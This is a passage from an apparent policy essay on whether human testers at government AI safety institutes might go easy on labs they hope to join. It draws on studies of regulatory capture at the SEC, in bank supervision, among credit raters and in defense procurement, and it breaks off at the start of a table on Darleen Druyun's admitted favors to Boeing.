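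Brezis and Weiss add that the regulator's current salary can't affect whether the regulator chooses to be strict or lax, because it is the same either way. Better pay at AISI could still help in practice. It would make a lab job less of an improvement and give testers more to lose if caught softening a finding.

*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (DeChiara and Schwarz, 2023) proposes that officials can learn what a company rewards by watching whom it hires, without the two sides ever discussing a deal. Ordinary anti-corruption policies do little against this, since there may be no payment or message for an investigator to find. CAISI's testers have few examples to learn from. Paul Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board suggests that public criticism doesn't rule someone out. A junior tester whose report delayed a launch might still expect the company to be less willing to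 hire them.

For the bargain to work, the company also has to notice the favor. If a tester stops early, the company sees only a short list of findings. It can't tell whether she was lenient or unskilled, and it has no reason to hire an unskilled tester. The favor is much easier to notice if she finds a serious flaw, shows it to the company and then describes it mildly to ministers.

### Schooling and signaling

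*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) sets out the schooling hypothesis as a rival to quid pro quo. It holds that if banks will pay for people who understand complicated rules, regulators have a reason to favor such rules and learn them thoroughly. The public then suffers from too much complexity rather than from laxity. In a separate working paper, Brezis calls what officials accumulate in this way "bureaucratic capital" and argues that they build up too much of it, which slows economic growth.

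Staff at an AI institute could similarly design tests that only they could interpret, so that developers would need to hire them. AISI's decision to give away its Inspect software is some evidence against this. Testers who expected to work for audit firms might also recommend more outside audits than the risks justify.

A regulator who hopes to work in industry may try to acquire a skill (schooling) or prove it to employers who can't observe it directly (signaling). Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argues that both can benefit the government. Studying an industry to improve her job prospects may also make the regulator better at her present job, and she may regulate more aggressively to show the firm what she can do. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues combine the two ideas in their "human capital hypothesis", under which lawyers at the Securities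 and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, might enforce the law more aggressively to develop their expertise or to display it. The rival possibility is that they enforce it less strictly to please the law firms they hope to join.

Some lawyers find the optimistic view more natural. An article on JD Supra, a legal news site, argues that a government lawyer who wants to earn a lot later should be highly effective now. It cites law professor David Zaring, who thinks people greatly overstate how much the revolving door explains.

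A tester at an institute might choose different work depending on whether she wants to build her skills (schooling) or show them to employers (signaling). A month of failed attacks on a safeguard may teach her a great deal but gives her little to show an employer. If she wants to impress employers, she would prefer a dramatic break-in, even if studying a duller risk, such as a model that gives slightly wrong medical doses, was a better use of her time. She would still be strict, but employers' preferences would determine which risks she tested.

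Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, gives another reason why the revolving door might help. He models utilities and their regulators as players who interact repeatedly and respond to each other's past actions. When managers and regulators all serve fixed terms that end together, firms have little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and a revolving door can strengthen that incentive by giving people a reason to care about what happens after their present job. AI developers might similarly share more about their safeguards with testers who need a good reputation in the industry, though Salant's model is about investment, not disclosure.

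### Why tolerating some collusion can raise effort

Che argues that a government can sometimes gain by tolerating secret deals between regulators and firms. Monitoring takes effort, and a regulator must find something before she can sell her silence about it, so the hope of a deal makes her look harder. Some deals then fall through, and the government receives findings she would not otherwise have made.

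Suppose a regulator with no hope of a deal finds 40 of a firm's 100 violations and reports them all. If she hopes for a deal, she finds 80. If she then makes deals to keep quiet about 20 of them, she reports the other 60, so the government still gains. If she makes deals on 60, she reports only 20, and the government would have done better to prevent the deals. In this example, the government gains as long as she makes deals on fewer than half of the violations she finds.

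Che's reasoning is a weak argument for tolerating deals between testers and companies in AI testing, where one hidden finding about biological weapons could outweigh many extra reports of minor flaws. But it does show why a tester who works hard may not report honestly. A company might most want to hire a tester who demonstrates her skill by searching hard and her goodwill by reporting gently.

### Cultural capture

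James Kwak, a law professor, developed the idea of cultural capture to explain why American bank regulators so often sided with banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Many of the regulators seem to have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes three kinds of influence, none involving bribes or evidence, that could explain why they found this idea so persuasive.

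**Identity.** People trust members of their own group more, even when they were assigned to it at random. Kwak cites a study of a Swiss military training program in which participants trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. He writes that financial regulators and the industry's representatives were "really the same people, only at different points in their careers". In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial company. An executive there introduced himself to an employee of the company's existing regulator, thinking the employee was one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

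People defer to those with high status, even on subjects where the status is irrelevant. In one experiment, participants offered more money to people who had supposedly done well on a trivia quiz but whom the researchers had in effect picked at random. Banks had wealth, glamor and Nobel-winning economists on their side. Frontier labs have the most advanced models and the best-paid researchers in their field, and a tester may feel uncomfortable telling those researchers that they have missed something.

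**Relationships.** People find it harder to harm the interests of someone they see regularly. Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers, whose speed depended on how fast the colleagues behind them worked, but only if they often shared shifts with those colleagues. Even a tester who has no interest in a private-sector job can feel this pressure from a former colleague at a lab or an engineer she has met through testing.

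Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where officials resemble the people they oversee, have many social ties to them, and face technical questions without clear answers, and where the industry has high status and an inspiring purpose. AI testing meets all of these conditions. But Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they want to protect the environment. Testers who joined AISI because they fear advanced AI may be similarly protected from capture, at least until they start to see a lab's safety team as part of their own group.

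This influence is difficult to prove. In a 2013 blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak acknowledged that the hard part was separating cultural capture from ideology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them and that data on officials' social lives is hard to find.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, reviewing newer research, reject the old view that powerful firms inevitably get their way. A tester could trust one lab slightly too much and still find most of its model's dangerous flaws.

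### A small model of a tester's choice

Quid pro quo, schooling and signaling all depend on how a tester's behavior changes her chance of getting a job. A simple model makes the disagreement between them easier to see. It has four symbols:

- *s* is the tester's stringency.
- *p(s)* is the chance that a developer offers her a job, given that stringency.
- *D* is her gain in lifetime pay if she takes the job.
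- *C* is the expected cost of being caught shading a finding, which is the chance that someone catches her multiplied by what she would then lose.

A tester who cares only about money compares her honest level of stringency with a more lenient one. Leniency pays only if:

[*p*(lenient) − *p*(honest)] × *D* > *C*

Suppose *D* is $900,000, which is about four years of the difference between AISI's top technical salary and the upper end of the labs' usual range, before tax and excluding company shares. If leniency raises her chance of an offer from 20% to 25%, it is worth 5% of $900,000, or $45,000, to her on average. This is 45 times the average value of softer wording to the tester with $2 million in shares in the earlier example.

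Whether the tester is lenient depends on *C*, the expected cost of getting caught. Suppose that leniency would bring her $45,000 and getting caught would cost her $500,000 in future earnings. If the chance of getting caught is 9%, *C* is also $45,000 and she gains nothing. If the chance is 2%, *C* is $10,000 and leniency leaves her $35,000 ahead. The chance may well be low at a testing institute, because it is hard to spot a test that stopped too early.

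Now suppose the lab wants people who are good at breaking models, and a strict record raises her chance of an offer from 20% to 25%. Leniency then lowers her expected earnings by $45,000, even if nobody ever catches her. Strict testing is worth it to her if she values the extra effort at less than that. She is as free to move to the lab as before and the pay gap is the same, but both now give her a reason to test strictly.

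The pay gap alone therefore can't show whether testers are lenient. If *D* doubles to $1.8 million, the temptation to be lenient doubles to $90,000 in the first case, and so does the reward for strictness in the second. The effect depends on what the company rewards, which may differ even within one company. The head of a lab's red team probably wants the tester who found the most flaws, while the lab's government relations office may prefer someone who never embarrassed the lab. Eckstein (2026) argues for a context-based approach to regulating the revolving door, which makes sense if the same move can create opposite incentives.

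Governments could also try to raise *C*. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. A flat fee doesn't encourage these regulators to invest in good tests if the government can't tell good regulators from bad ones. Paying them only when they catch unsafe behavior also works poorly, because companies behave more safely under a good regulator, so it has little to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behavior that they should have detected.

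A government institute could hold testers responsible for serious flaws they should have found. Nobody would have to prove whether a tester missed a flaw through favoritism or carelessness. But someone else would have to find the flaw first, and testers might avoid the models that are hardest to test.

### Predictions that could separate the hypotheses

The four hypotheses make different predictions about whom companies hire, when a tester's behavior changes and which companies it affects.

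| Hypothesis | Whom companies hire | When behavior changes | Which companies it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quid pro quo | Testers who did them favors | More lenient as a move approaches | Likely next employers |
| Schooling | Testers who know complex or new methods | Strict or more complex throughout, especially while methods are new | All companies alike |
| Signaling | Testers with impressive findings | Stricter as a move approaches | Companies whose flaws would impress an employer |
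| Cultural capture | No clear prediction | Lenient from the start, or increasingly so with contact | Former employers, admired companies and those where friends work |

The behavior of a former Google DeepMind researcher at AISI who hopes to join Anthropic could help distinguish these explanations. Under quid pro quo, she would be gentler with Anthropic's models, particularly in her last months at AISI. Cultural capture would instead make her gentler with DeepMind's, even if she never plans to go back. If she becomes stricter with Anthropic just before applying there, signaling is the more likely explanation.

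If testers who never leave the institute are as lenient as those who later join labs, expected job offers can't be the main cause of the leniency. The main cause might instead be relationships with lab staff or the institute's need to keep its access to models.

Researchers can also study the timing of job moves without reading any reports. Lucca and colleagues reason that, under quid pro quo, fewer regulators should leave for banks during strict enforcement, because banks don't reward strictness. Under schooling, more people should enter regulation during strict periods to learn the new rules, and more should leave to sell what they have learned. They call this test somewhat naive because industry-wide totals could hide favoritism in particular cases. The test also can't cleanly separate schooling from signaling, because officials have more chances to impress during strict periods.

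In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio describe critics' concern that officials may be lenient to signal interest in a job. But a tester could be lenient with her next employer without intending to do it a favor. She may sincerely think, for example, that Anthropic is the most careful lab, which would make her both more trusting of its models and keener to work there. Comparing her reports with those of colleagues who tested the same models would help show whether she was unusually lenient, but not why.

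### Where the model fails

Testers want things other than money. Someone who gave up $1 million to work at AISI is unlikely to soften a finding for $45,000. The model can allow for this by adding another cost, *M*, the amount it would take to make a tester betray her own standards. Leniency then benefits her only if its financial value exceeds *C* + *M*. For some testers, *M* may be so large that no realistic job offer would sway them, but an institute can't measure *M* in a job interview.

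The model also assumes that a tester who softens a report does so deliberately. The threat of punishment deters someone who does, but not someone who has persuaded herself that the AI model is safe. Kwak points out that people tend to adjust their beliefs to fit their actions. A regulator who thinks free markets help ordinary people can side with banks, and improve her job prospects, without feeling that she has betrayed anyone. Similarly, a tester who believes that a lab's own safety team will catch whatever she misses can stop testing early without feeling guilty.

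Asking people to argue against their own position may reduce bias. Kwak cites an experiment in which participants playing plaintiffs and defendants had to list the weaknesses in their own cases. This removed their self-serving bias and made settlements easier to reach. He also suggests giving agencies a permanent devil's advocate. At an AI institute, that person could argue that a reassuring result came from a weak test.

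Finally, testers work in teams. Suppose five people review a report and one of them, acting alone, has a 20% chance of getting the report's wording softened. If the developer rewards her only when the wording changes, the $45,000 incentive falls to $9,000. Her colleagues may also ask why she wants the change, which raises *C*. These protections are strongest when the reviewers have different backgrounds and plans. If all five used to work at the same lab, or hope to work there, they may agree on the softer wording without anyone arguing for it.

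## What studies of financial regulation found

Financial regulators leave records that outsiders can study. Court dockets list the government lawyers on a case, rating agencies date their ratings, and two different examiners take turns grading some banks. Researchers have used these records to compare officials who later joined the industry with colleagues who stayed, which nobody appears to have done for AI testers. The findings vary, partly because the studies measure very different decisions, from suing a company to grading its debt. In 2019 Cox and Thomas called the research on departing staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) inconclusive.

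### SEC lawyers who left for law firms

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) is the most detailed study of individual enforcers. It tracks 336 SEC lawyers named in the dockets of 284 civil cases filed between 1990 and 2007 over false company accounts. By July 2011, 58% of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere.

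The researchers couldn't judge a lawyer by wins because 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement can mean that either side gave in. They used three other signs of toughness: how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Charging a chief executive makes an enemy of someone influential, so a lawyer worried about her next job might avoid it.

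Lawyers who left for law firms had records much like those of other SEC lawyers. They collected more money in the cases that produced any, but showed no clear difference on the other two measures. A pattern appeared only when the researchers separated the law firms by how often they had defended clients in the sample. Latham & Watkins, for example, had defended clients in six cases. Lawyers who went to firms with more of these cases had been tougher at the SEC. One additional case, roughly the difference between the middle of the range and the top quarter, was associated with 28% more in damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

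This is the opposite of what the quid pro quo hypothesis predicts. The firms with the most to gain from a lenient SEC lawyer hired lawyers who had been tough on other law firms' clients, which fits the schooling or signaling hypothesis better. The result for chief executives is the weakest of the three because it just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

Talent could also explain the pattern, because good lawyers get both better results and better job offers. The lawyers who left were more likely to have degrees from elite law schools. deHaan and colleagues still found the pattern after adjusting for each lawyer's estimated likelihood of leaving. They argue that which explanation is right may not matter for policy, since the SEC gets tough enforcement either way. But it matters for predicting what a job ban would do. If the prospect of future jobs makes lawyers work harder,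 a ban would reduce their effort, but if talented lawyers just leave more often, a ban might only make them harder to recruit.

### Where some leniency appeared

deHaan and colleagues then looked at six situations in which the temptation to go easy should be strongest.

| Situation | What they found |
|---|---|
| The lawyer worked at SEC headquarters in Washington and later joined a firm that often opposed the SEC | Fewer criminal proceedings, no difference in damages or charges against chief executives |
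| The defending law firms employed more former SEC lawyers | Lower damages, no difference on the other measures |
| The case ended in the lawyer's last year at the SEC | Fewer charges against chief executives, no difference on the other measures |
| The accused company was in the lawyer's own area | More criminal proceedings if the lawyer was bound for a specialist firm |
| The lawyer was early in their career | No difference |
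| The lawyer joined a firm that had worked alongside a firm they had opposed | Only four instances, too few to show anything |

No lawyer in the sample joined a firm that they had personally litigated against.

There is some evidence of leniency, but it is weak. The researchers checked five of these situations against three outcomes each, and at the looser 10% significance level, chance alone would produce one or two apparent effects in 15 comparisons. The last-year result is particularly weak. Only 15 departing lawyers had both a case in their final year and an earlier one, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared each lawyer's final-year cases with that lawyer's earlier ones. The abstract of the published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), mentions only Washington and the former SEC lawyers at defending firms.

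The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges. An official who wants to please a future employer could do much more by closing an investigation early, and the SEC doesn't publish the cases it drops. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by looking at scandals with heavy press coverage, where the SEC had little choice but to act and any favoritism would have to show up later in the case. They found none, but the test is indirect. Most of the lawyers they studied also belonged to the trial unit, which takes over after others have decided to file charges. The study therefore provides little evidence about the investigators, whose choices about where to look and when to stop are closer to those of an AI tester.

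In *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected more broadly that the revolving door's subtler effects may escape this kind of analysis. It was responding to Robert Khuzami, a former SEC enforcement director who joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. Khuzami had cited an academic study of SEC lawyers' careers, apparently an early version of this one, as evidence that the revolving door doesn't weaken enforcement. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, examined how the study measured the lawyers' incentives and the SEC's strictness. As deHaan and colleagues acknowledge, an average can hide a few serious favors.

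### Former officials and their old colleagues

The lower damages against firms with many SEC alumni suggest that former officials may influence colleagues who stayed. There is more evidence from comment letters, in which SEC staff question a company's filing and may get the company to amend it. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) found that companies that involved former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending their filings than companies that used other lawyers. That would lower a 50% chance of amending to about 40%. Shares of the companies that involved former SEC lawyers also did 3.9 percentage points better after the letter.

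The effect came from lawyers who had recently left the SEC, which the researchers attribute to familiarity with colleagues who were still there. That is plausible, but recent leavers also know which answers currently satisfy the staff, so they may write better replies even to people they don't know. Careful companies may also be more likely to hire such lawyers. The study measures what former SEC staff achieved for clients, but it doesn't show whether current staff did them favors.

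Lawyers rarely move between the SEC's enforcement division and plaintiffs' work, such as representing investors who sue companies over fraud, though the SEC has long described these private suits as an essential supplement to its own work. An article on ProMarket, a website of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, reports that none of the lawyers its author identified in the enforcement division in 2015 left for traditional plaintiffs' work, and only five of those identified in 2019 had ever done any. The author suggests that this may be cultural capture, with SEC lawyers seeing defense lawyers as their peers and plaintiffs' lawyers as outsiders.

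Pay or the nature of the work might explain the one-sidedness just as well, but it would still be worth checking for at an AI institute. Testers might come from labs and leave for labs, but never come from or join the groups that sue or campaign against labs. A count of moves to labs alone would miss half of that pattern.

### Regulators who came from the industry

Most studies cover the jobs officials took after leaving government, and far fewer cover the jobs they held before joining. deHaan and colleagues looked at both. They had information about earlier jobs for 195 of their 666 pairings of a lawyer with a case, and in 141 of these the lawyer had come from a private law firm. These lawyers were neither softer nor tougher than the rest, whether or not their old firm often defended clients against the SEC.

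This is the most direct evidence on inbound moves in these studies, and it is mildly reassuring about hiring from labs. But the sample is so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect, and a lawyer who used to defend many companies is in a different position from a tester who spent five years building one company's models. Loyalty to a former employer would show up in cases involving that employer, which the study didn't examine separately.

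By contrast, two studies of broadcasting regulation from 1979 and 1986, cited by deHaan and colleagues, found that members of the Federal Communications Commission with industry experience were more supportive of the industry. Dal Bó has questioned both results because it is hard to separate the effect of a commissioner's old job from that of their political party. A president who wants a business-friendly commission may choose people from business who would have voted the same way without that experience. The same problem would arise at an AI institute if a government that wanted lighter testing deliberately hired from labs.

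### When bank regulators change jobs

To study when bank regulators change jobs, Lucca and colleagues collected 34,064 career histories of current and former US bank regulators from a professional networking website. They compared job changes with the number of severe enforcement orders in each state and year. These orders included those to stop unsafe practices and to remove deposit insurance.

Departures for private jobs rose slightly while enforcement was strict, the opposite of what the quid pro quo hypothesis predicts. Moves into regulation rose about six times as much. Both changes fit the schooling hypothesis.

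A simpler explanation for the arrivals, though, is that when banks get into trouble, agencies issue more orders, need more staff and have plenty of laid-off bankers to choose from. Lucca and colleagues found that people moved into regulation where banks were failing. They compared states within the same year, which rules out a national recession as the cause but not a local one. The extra departures are harder to explain this way, unless troubled banks were hiring former regulators to help them comply with the orders, in which case the banks were still paying for expertise.

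The researchers caution that such totals can't rule out favoritism in particular cases. Lucca also worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of one of the regulators in the study, although the paper includes a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the Fed's views.

The career histories also show that skilled staff are hard to keep. About 88% of the regulators who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who started two decades later. The median stay was six years, and people with graduate degrees stayed about two years less than others. AISI is likely to have at least as much trouble keeping skilled staff, given how much AI labs pay.

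### What banks gain from hiring regulators

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at financial firms from 2001 to 2015 who had worked for the Fed, the SEC or other US financial regulators. The number of these executives per firm rose by 24% over the period. Emery and Faccio, in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, cite the same research as finding that 31% of 994 publicly traded financial firms had at least one director or senior executive with this background.

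Shive and Forster found that in the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, both stock market and balance sheet measures of its risk fell, and the firm did more to manage risk. The change was largest when the recruit came from an agency that directly monitors how much risk firms take. They did not find this change at unregulated firms. Former regulators also earned more than comparable executives.

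According to a summary of *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, when a firm announced that it had appointed a former regulator, its share price rose that day by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. The average was 0.8% for appointments to the board or the top three executive jobs. For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.6% rise is $60 million.

The fall in risk suggests that firms hired former regulators for their knowledge of risk and of the rules, since risk would probably have risen if firms had hired them mainly to get away with more. But a firm that has already decided to be more careful may hire a former regulator as part of that decision, in which case the hire didn't cause the fall. The share price is even harder to interpret, because investors would welcome both a skilled risk manager and a well-connected fixer. Lower risk after the move also isn't evidence of how the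 official treated the firm before it.

### Two examiners for the same bank

Ideally, a test of whether an overseer is lenient would have someone else judge the same company. American bank supervision comes close to this. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. Because the schedule is fixed, neither can time its inspections to a bank's good or bad health. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare state and federal ratings of the same banks.

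Examiners give each bank an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. In a 2013 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues report that federal examiners lowered grades almost twice as often as state examiners, who then partly reversed this by raising grades more often. The gap was largest in the grade for management quality, which depends most on the examiner's judgment. AI testers have similar discretion in how they word an ambiguous result.

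The leniency may have done harm. States with softer examiners had more bank failures, and a bank with a gap one standard deviation larger between its federal and state grades was 40% more likely to end up in severe distress. The stricter federal examiners didn't seem to reduce lending, at least in the short run. The researchers don't claim that soft grades caused the failures, because states differ in other ways too.

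They then asked why state examiners were softer. Local unemployment explained the most, which suggests that states were protecting their economies during downturns. Lack of money and skilled staff also mattered. They found no support for what they call the corruption hypothesis, which includes the revolving door. Lucca and colleagues report from the same research that state regulators who gave harsher grades had higher turnover into private jobs, which is the opposite of what that hypothesis would predict.

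The cause of the gap is less certain than the gap itself. The fixed rotation allows a convincing comparison of state and federal examiners, but it can't show why some states are more lenient than others. The researchers' explanation also changed. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states. This doesn't contradict the later finding on revolving doors, because local banks can capture regulators without anyone changing jobs, but it shows how much the interpretation depended on the analysis. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, told American Banker in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* that he had no conclusive evidence that state examiners go easy on banks to protect their own budgets.

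This study is a reason not to blame every lenient result on job offers. State examiners were lenient because of the agency they worked for, including what it could afford and whom it wanted to protect. Banks can also change supervisors by changing their charter, and their choice of state was related to how lenient its examiners were. An AI institute that depends on labs to grant access voluntarily faces a similar pressure, regardless of its testers' career plans.

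### Credit analysts who rated their future employers

Analysts at rating agencies such as Moody's work for private companies, but their job is similar to that of AI testers. Both examine a company's product or finances, reach a technical judgment and give a grade that other people rely on. Many analysts later work for the firms whose debt they rated. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes Barney Frank, a former congressman, as saying that it goes against human nature to criticize a company while hoping it will hire you.

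*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found evidence that credit analysts favored companies they later joined. The study compared analysts' ratings with those that other agencies gave the same companies. For example, an analyst's agency might normally rate a company one step higher than a competitor does. If the gap grows to two steps shortly before she joins the company, and her ratings of other companies don't change, the extra step looks like a favor to her future employer.

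The researchers found that analysts inflated ratings of their future employers before switching jobs, but found no evidence that they inflated the ratings of other firms they covered. The inflated ratings also appeared less informative when compared with market measures of the hiring firms' credit quality, so the analysts were probably not just noticing good news early.

The same analyst treated one firm differently from the others, so lack of skill or a generally friendly view of the industry can't easily explain the result. This is the clearest support for quid pro quo in these studies, but it doesn't prove that anyone struck a deal. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company may want to join it for that reason. The study also covers only analysts who moved, so it can't show how many others gave flattering ratings and never got an offer.

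Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. She linked analysts' careers to their ratings of securitized debt, which gives investors a share of the payments on a bundle of loans. The investment banks that arranged these deals more often hired the accurate analysts. Kempf also used two separate sources of variation in analysts' chances of joining a bank, and in both, accuracy improved as the chances rose. This makes it less likely that banks were simply hiring analysts who had always been accurate.

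### How both findings can be true

Kempf looked mainly at how well analysts rated securities in general, while Cornaggia and colleagues looked at how analysts rated a firm just before joining it. An analyst can build a career on accurate ratings and still rate her future employer less accurately.

Suppose an ordinary analyst makes 40 errors in 200 ratings. An ambitious colleague works harder, hoping that a bank will notice, and makes only 30. In her last months, she also inflates all four of her ratings of her future employer. This brings her total to at most 34 errors, so she still looks better than average. But investors who bought that employer's debt got worse information than the ordinary analyst would have given them.

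Kempf's data contain a hint of this. According to a second ProMarket article, analysts who later changed jobs generally rated their future employers' securities no differently, but their performance on those securities started to deteriorate in their last year at Moody's. Similarly, according to deHaan and colleagues' summary, an early version of Cornaggia and colleagues' study found that analysts who joined firms they had rated tended to be tough raters until the last year before they left.

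The employers may also have had different reasons for hiring. A bank that arranges securitized deals needs someone who understands how agencies rate them, while a company that wants to borrow cheaply gains directly from a better rating. Even the bank's reason may not be good for the public, since someone who knows exactly how ratings work can help design a deal that barely earns a high one. A lab could similarly use a former tester to prepare a model for a test.

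### Deference among examiners inside banks

None of these studies can show what happens in a meeting. The best evidence on that comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which stations examiners at the largest banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis.

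Beim interviewed staff and wrote a confidential report that later became public. He described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and feared contradicting their own bosses. Managers wanted consensus and watered down examiners' findings to reach it. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if they were sometimes disruptive.

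Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked for several banks, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked for it inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding, and she lost her job in May 2012 because she refused.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014. In one excerpt, Fed staff discussed a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that their senior colleague considered legal but "shady". After he asked Goldman a fairly mild question about it, another team member worried that the team might discourage the bank from telling them about such deals in future.

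The New York Fed replied that it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision, and that it had fired Segarra entirely because of her performance. A federal judge had already dismissed her lawsuit in April 2014 because her complaint didn't fit the whistleblower law she relied on, without settling whether her superiors had been too soft on Goldman.

Segarra had a dispute with her employer, and journalists chose the excerpts, so the recordings can't show how typical such meetings were. Beim's interviews are better evidence of a wider problem, since the Fed commissioned them and the criticism came from its own staff. But he had no comparison group, and people looking back on a disaster may remember more deference than there was.

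The Fed staff in the Santander conversation deferred to Goldman because they wanted it to keep talking to them, a motive that doesn't depend on wanting a job there. They deferred even though the Fed had legal powers over Goldman that AISI doesn't have over any developer. Segarra's background is also evidence against the idea that people from industry are always soft on it. She came from banks and was, by her own account, the strictest person in the room.

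### Which explanation fits which decision

No single hypothesis wins across all of these studies. The kind of decision seems to matter more than whether the official later changed jobs.

| Decision | Best-fitting explanation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a company in court after filing charges | Schooling or signaling | Moderate |
| Rating securities in general | Signaling or schooling | Fairly strong |
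| Rating a future employer shortly before joining it | Quid pro quo | Fairly strong |
| Dealing with a company that uses former colleagues | Relationships, or the former colleagues' skill | Weak to moderate |
| Grading a bank during a local downturn | The agency's own priorities and resources | Strong on the leniency, moderate on its cause |
| Challenging a bank from inside it | Cultural capture and dependence on the bank for information | Weak, because it is mostly testimony |

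Strictness seems to improve job prospects when other employers can see it and it doesn't hurt the one hiring. A large court award is public, and it does little or no harm to the law firm that later hires the prosecutor. An accurate record across hundreds of ratings also impresses many banks at once. Leniency is more tempting when one company benefits, that company is about to make a job offer, and outsiders would struggle to tell a favor from an honest judgment.

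AI testing resembles both SEC enforcement and credit rating. Finding a dramatic flaw can build a tester's reputation across the industry, much as a big case can for a prosecutor. But SEC lawyers usually leave for law firms, while a tester who joins a frontier developer may have tested that company's product, which makes her more like the credit analysts. The finance studies therefore give the most reason to worry about a tester's last months before a move and about her findings on the company she is joining. They give much less reason to expect her to be lenient toward every developer throughout her time at the institute.

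## What the record in defense procurement shows

Unlike bank supervisors and SEC lawyers, who police companies, defense officials buy from them. A defense official can therefore favor a company by overpaying it or giving it a contract that a competitor should have won. The US government has counted how many of these officials go on to work for its contractors, and one official admitted in court that she had favored the company that later hired her.

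### How many officials move to contractors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has counted former Department of Defense officials working for contractors. Its counts cover people who had recently been senior officials (generals, admirals and top civil servants) or acquisition officials, who manage weapons programs or award contracts. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) found that 52 contractors employed 2,435 of these former officials in 2006. Its *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) found that 14 contractors employed 1,718 in 2019.

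For each count, GAO matched the department's records of everyone who had left over a six-year period with tax records and the contractors' own staff lists. The tax records were essential because the contractors' own counts were too low. For 2006, the contractors reported only 1,263 former officials, about half the number GAO found. For 2019, ten contractors reported 816, while GAO found 1,149. Several said that their business units kept staff records in different ways, and GAO found no rule requiring contractors to keep a list of former officials. A government that wants to count the AI testers who have moved to labs would do better to check tax records than to ask the labs.

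GAO looked at 14 contractors for 2019 instead of 52, so the lower total doesn't mean that fewer officials were moving. The 14 contractors employed 1.7% of the 100,660 senior and acquisition officials who left the department from 2014 to 2019, though this leaves out people who joined other contractors and anyone hired before 2017.

Nine weapons makers employed about 96% of the 1,718 officials. McKesson, which distributes medicines, had $2.7 billion in defense contracts that year but employed at most ten. General Atomics, a drone maker, had $1.5 billion and employed 38. Weapons makers may need people who understand weapons. A weapons contract probably also leaves more to an official's judgment than an order for medicine does, so knowing the right official may be worth more. Frontier labs resemble the weapons makers in both respects.

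GAO also examined how closely the officials' new jobs were related to their old ones. The 2008 study estimated from a random sample of job histories that at least 422 former officials could have been working on contracts that belonged to their old agency or command, and at least nine on the same contracts they had overseen. Such work can be legal, and GAO did not design the study to find violations. In 2021 it knew of only a handful of reported violations by former defense personnel over the previous decade. But the department's inspector general told GAO that his office doesn't track violations, so the true figure could be higher.

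In one known case, in 2017, a product manager in the Pentagon's digital service sought a job at Amazon and elsewhere while working on a major cloud computing contract. The inspector general found that he failed to disclose his talks with Amazon and made false statements about them. The Justice Department declined to prosecute.

*Three Steps to Help Stop the Pentagon's Revolving Door*, by the watchdog group POGO, gives a narrower, unofficial count of 380 high-ranking Pentagon officials who left between 2008 and 2018 and almost immediately became lobbyists, board members, executives or consultants for defense contractors.

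None of these counts shows whether the officials were lenient, because each would count an official who drove a hard bargain with Raytheon the same as one who overpaid it by $50 million.

### Darleen Druyun's favors to Boeing

Darleen Druyun was the Air Force's top career procurement official from 1993 until she retired in November 2002. She joined Boeing in January 2003. Defense contractors had described her as a formidable opponent, but she later admitted that Boeing's favors had influenced several of her decisions. In *Darleen Druyun*, Branstetter (2005), an Air Force lawyer, summarizes her admissions to the court.

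| Year | Decision | Value | What she admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
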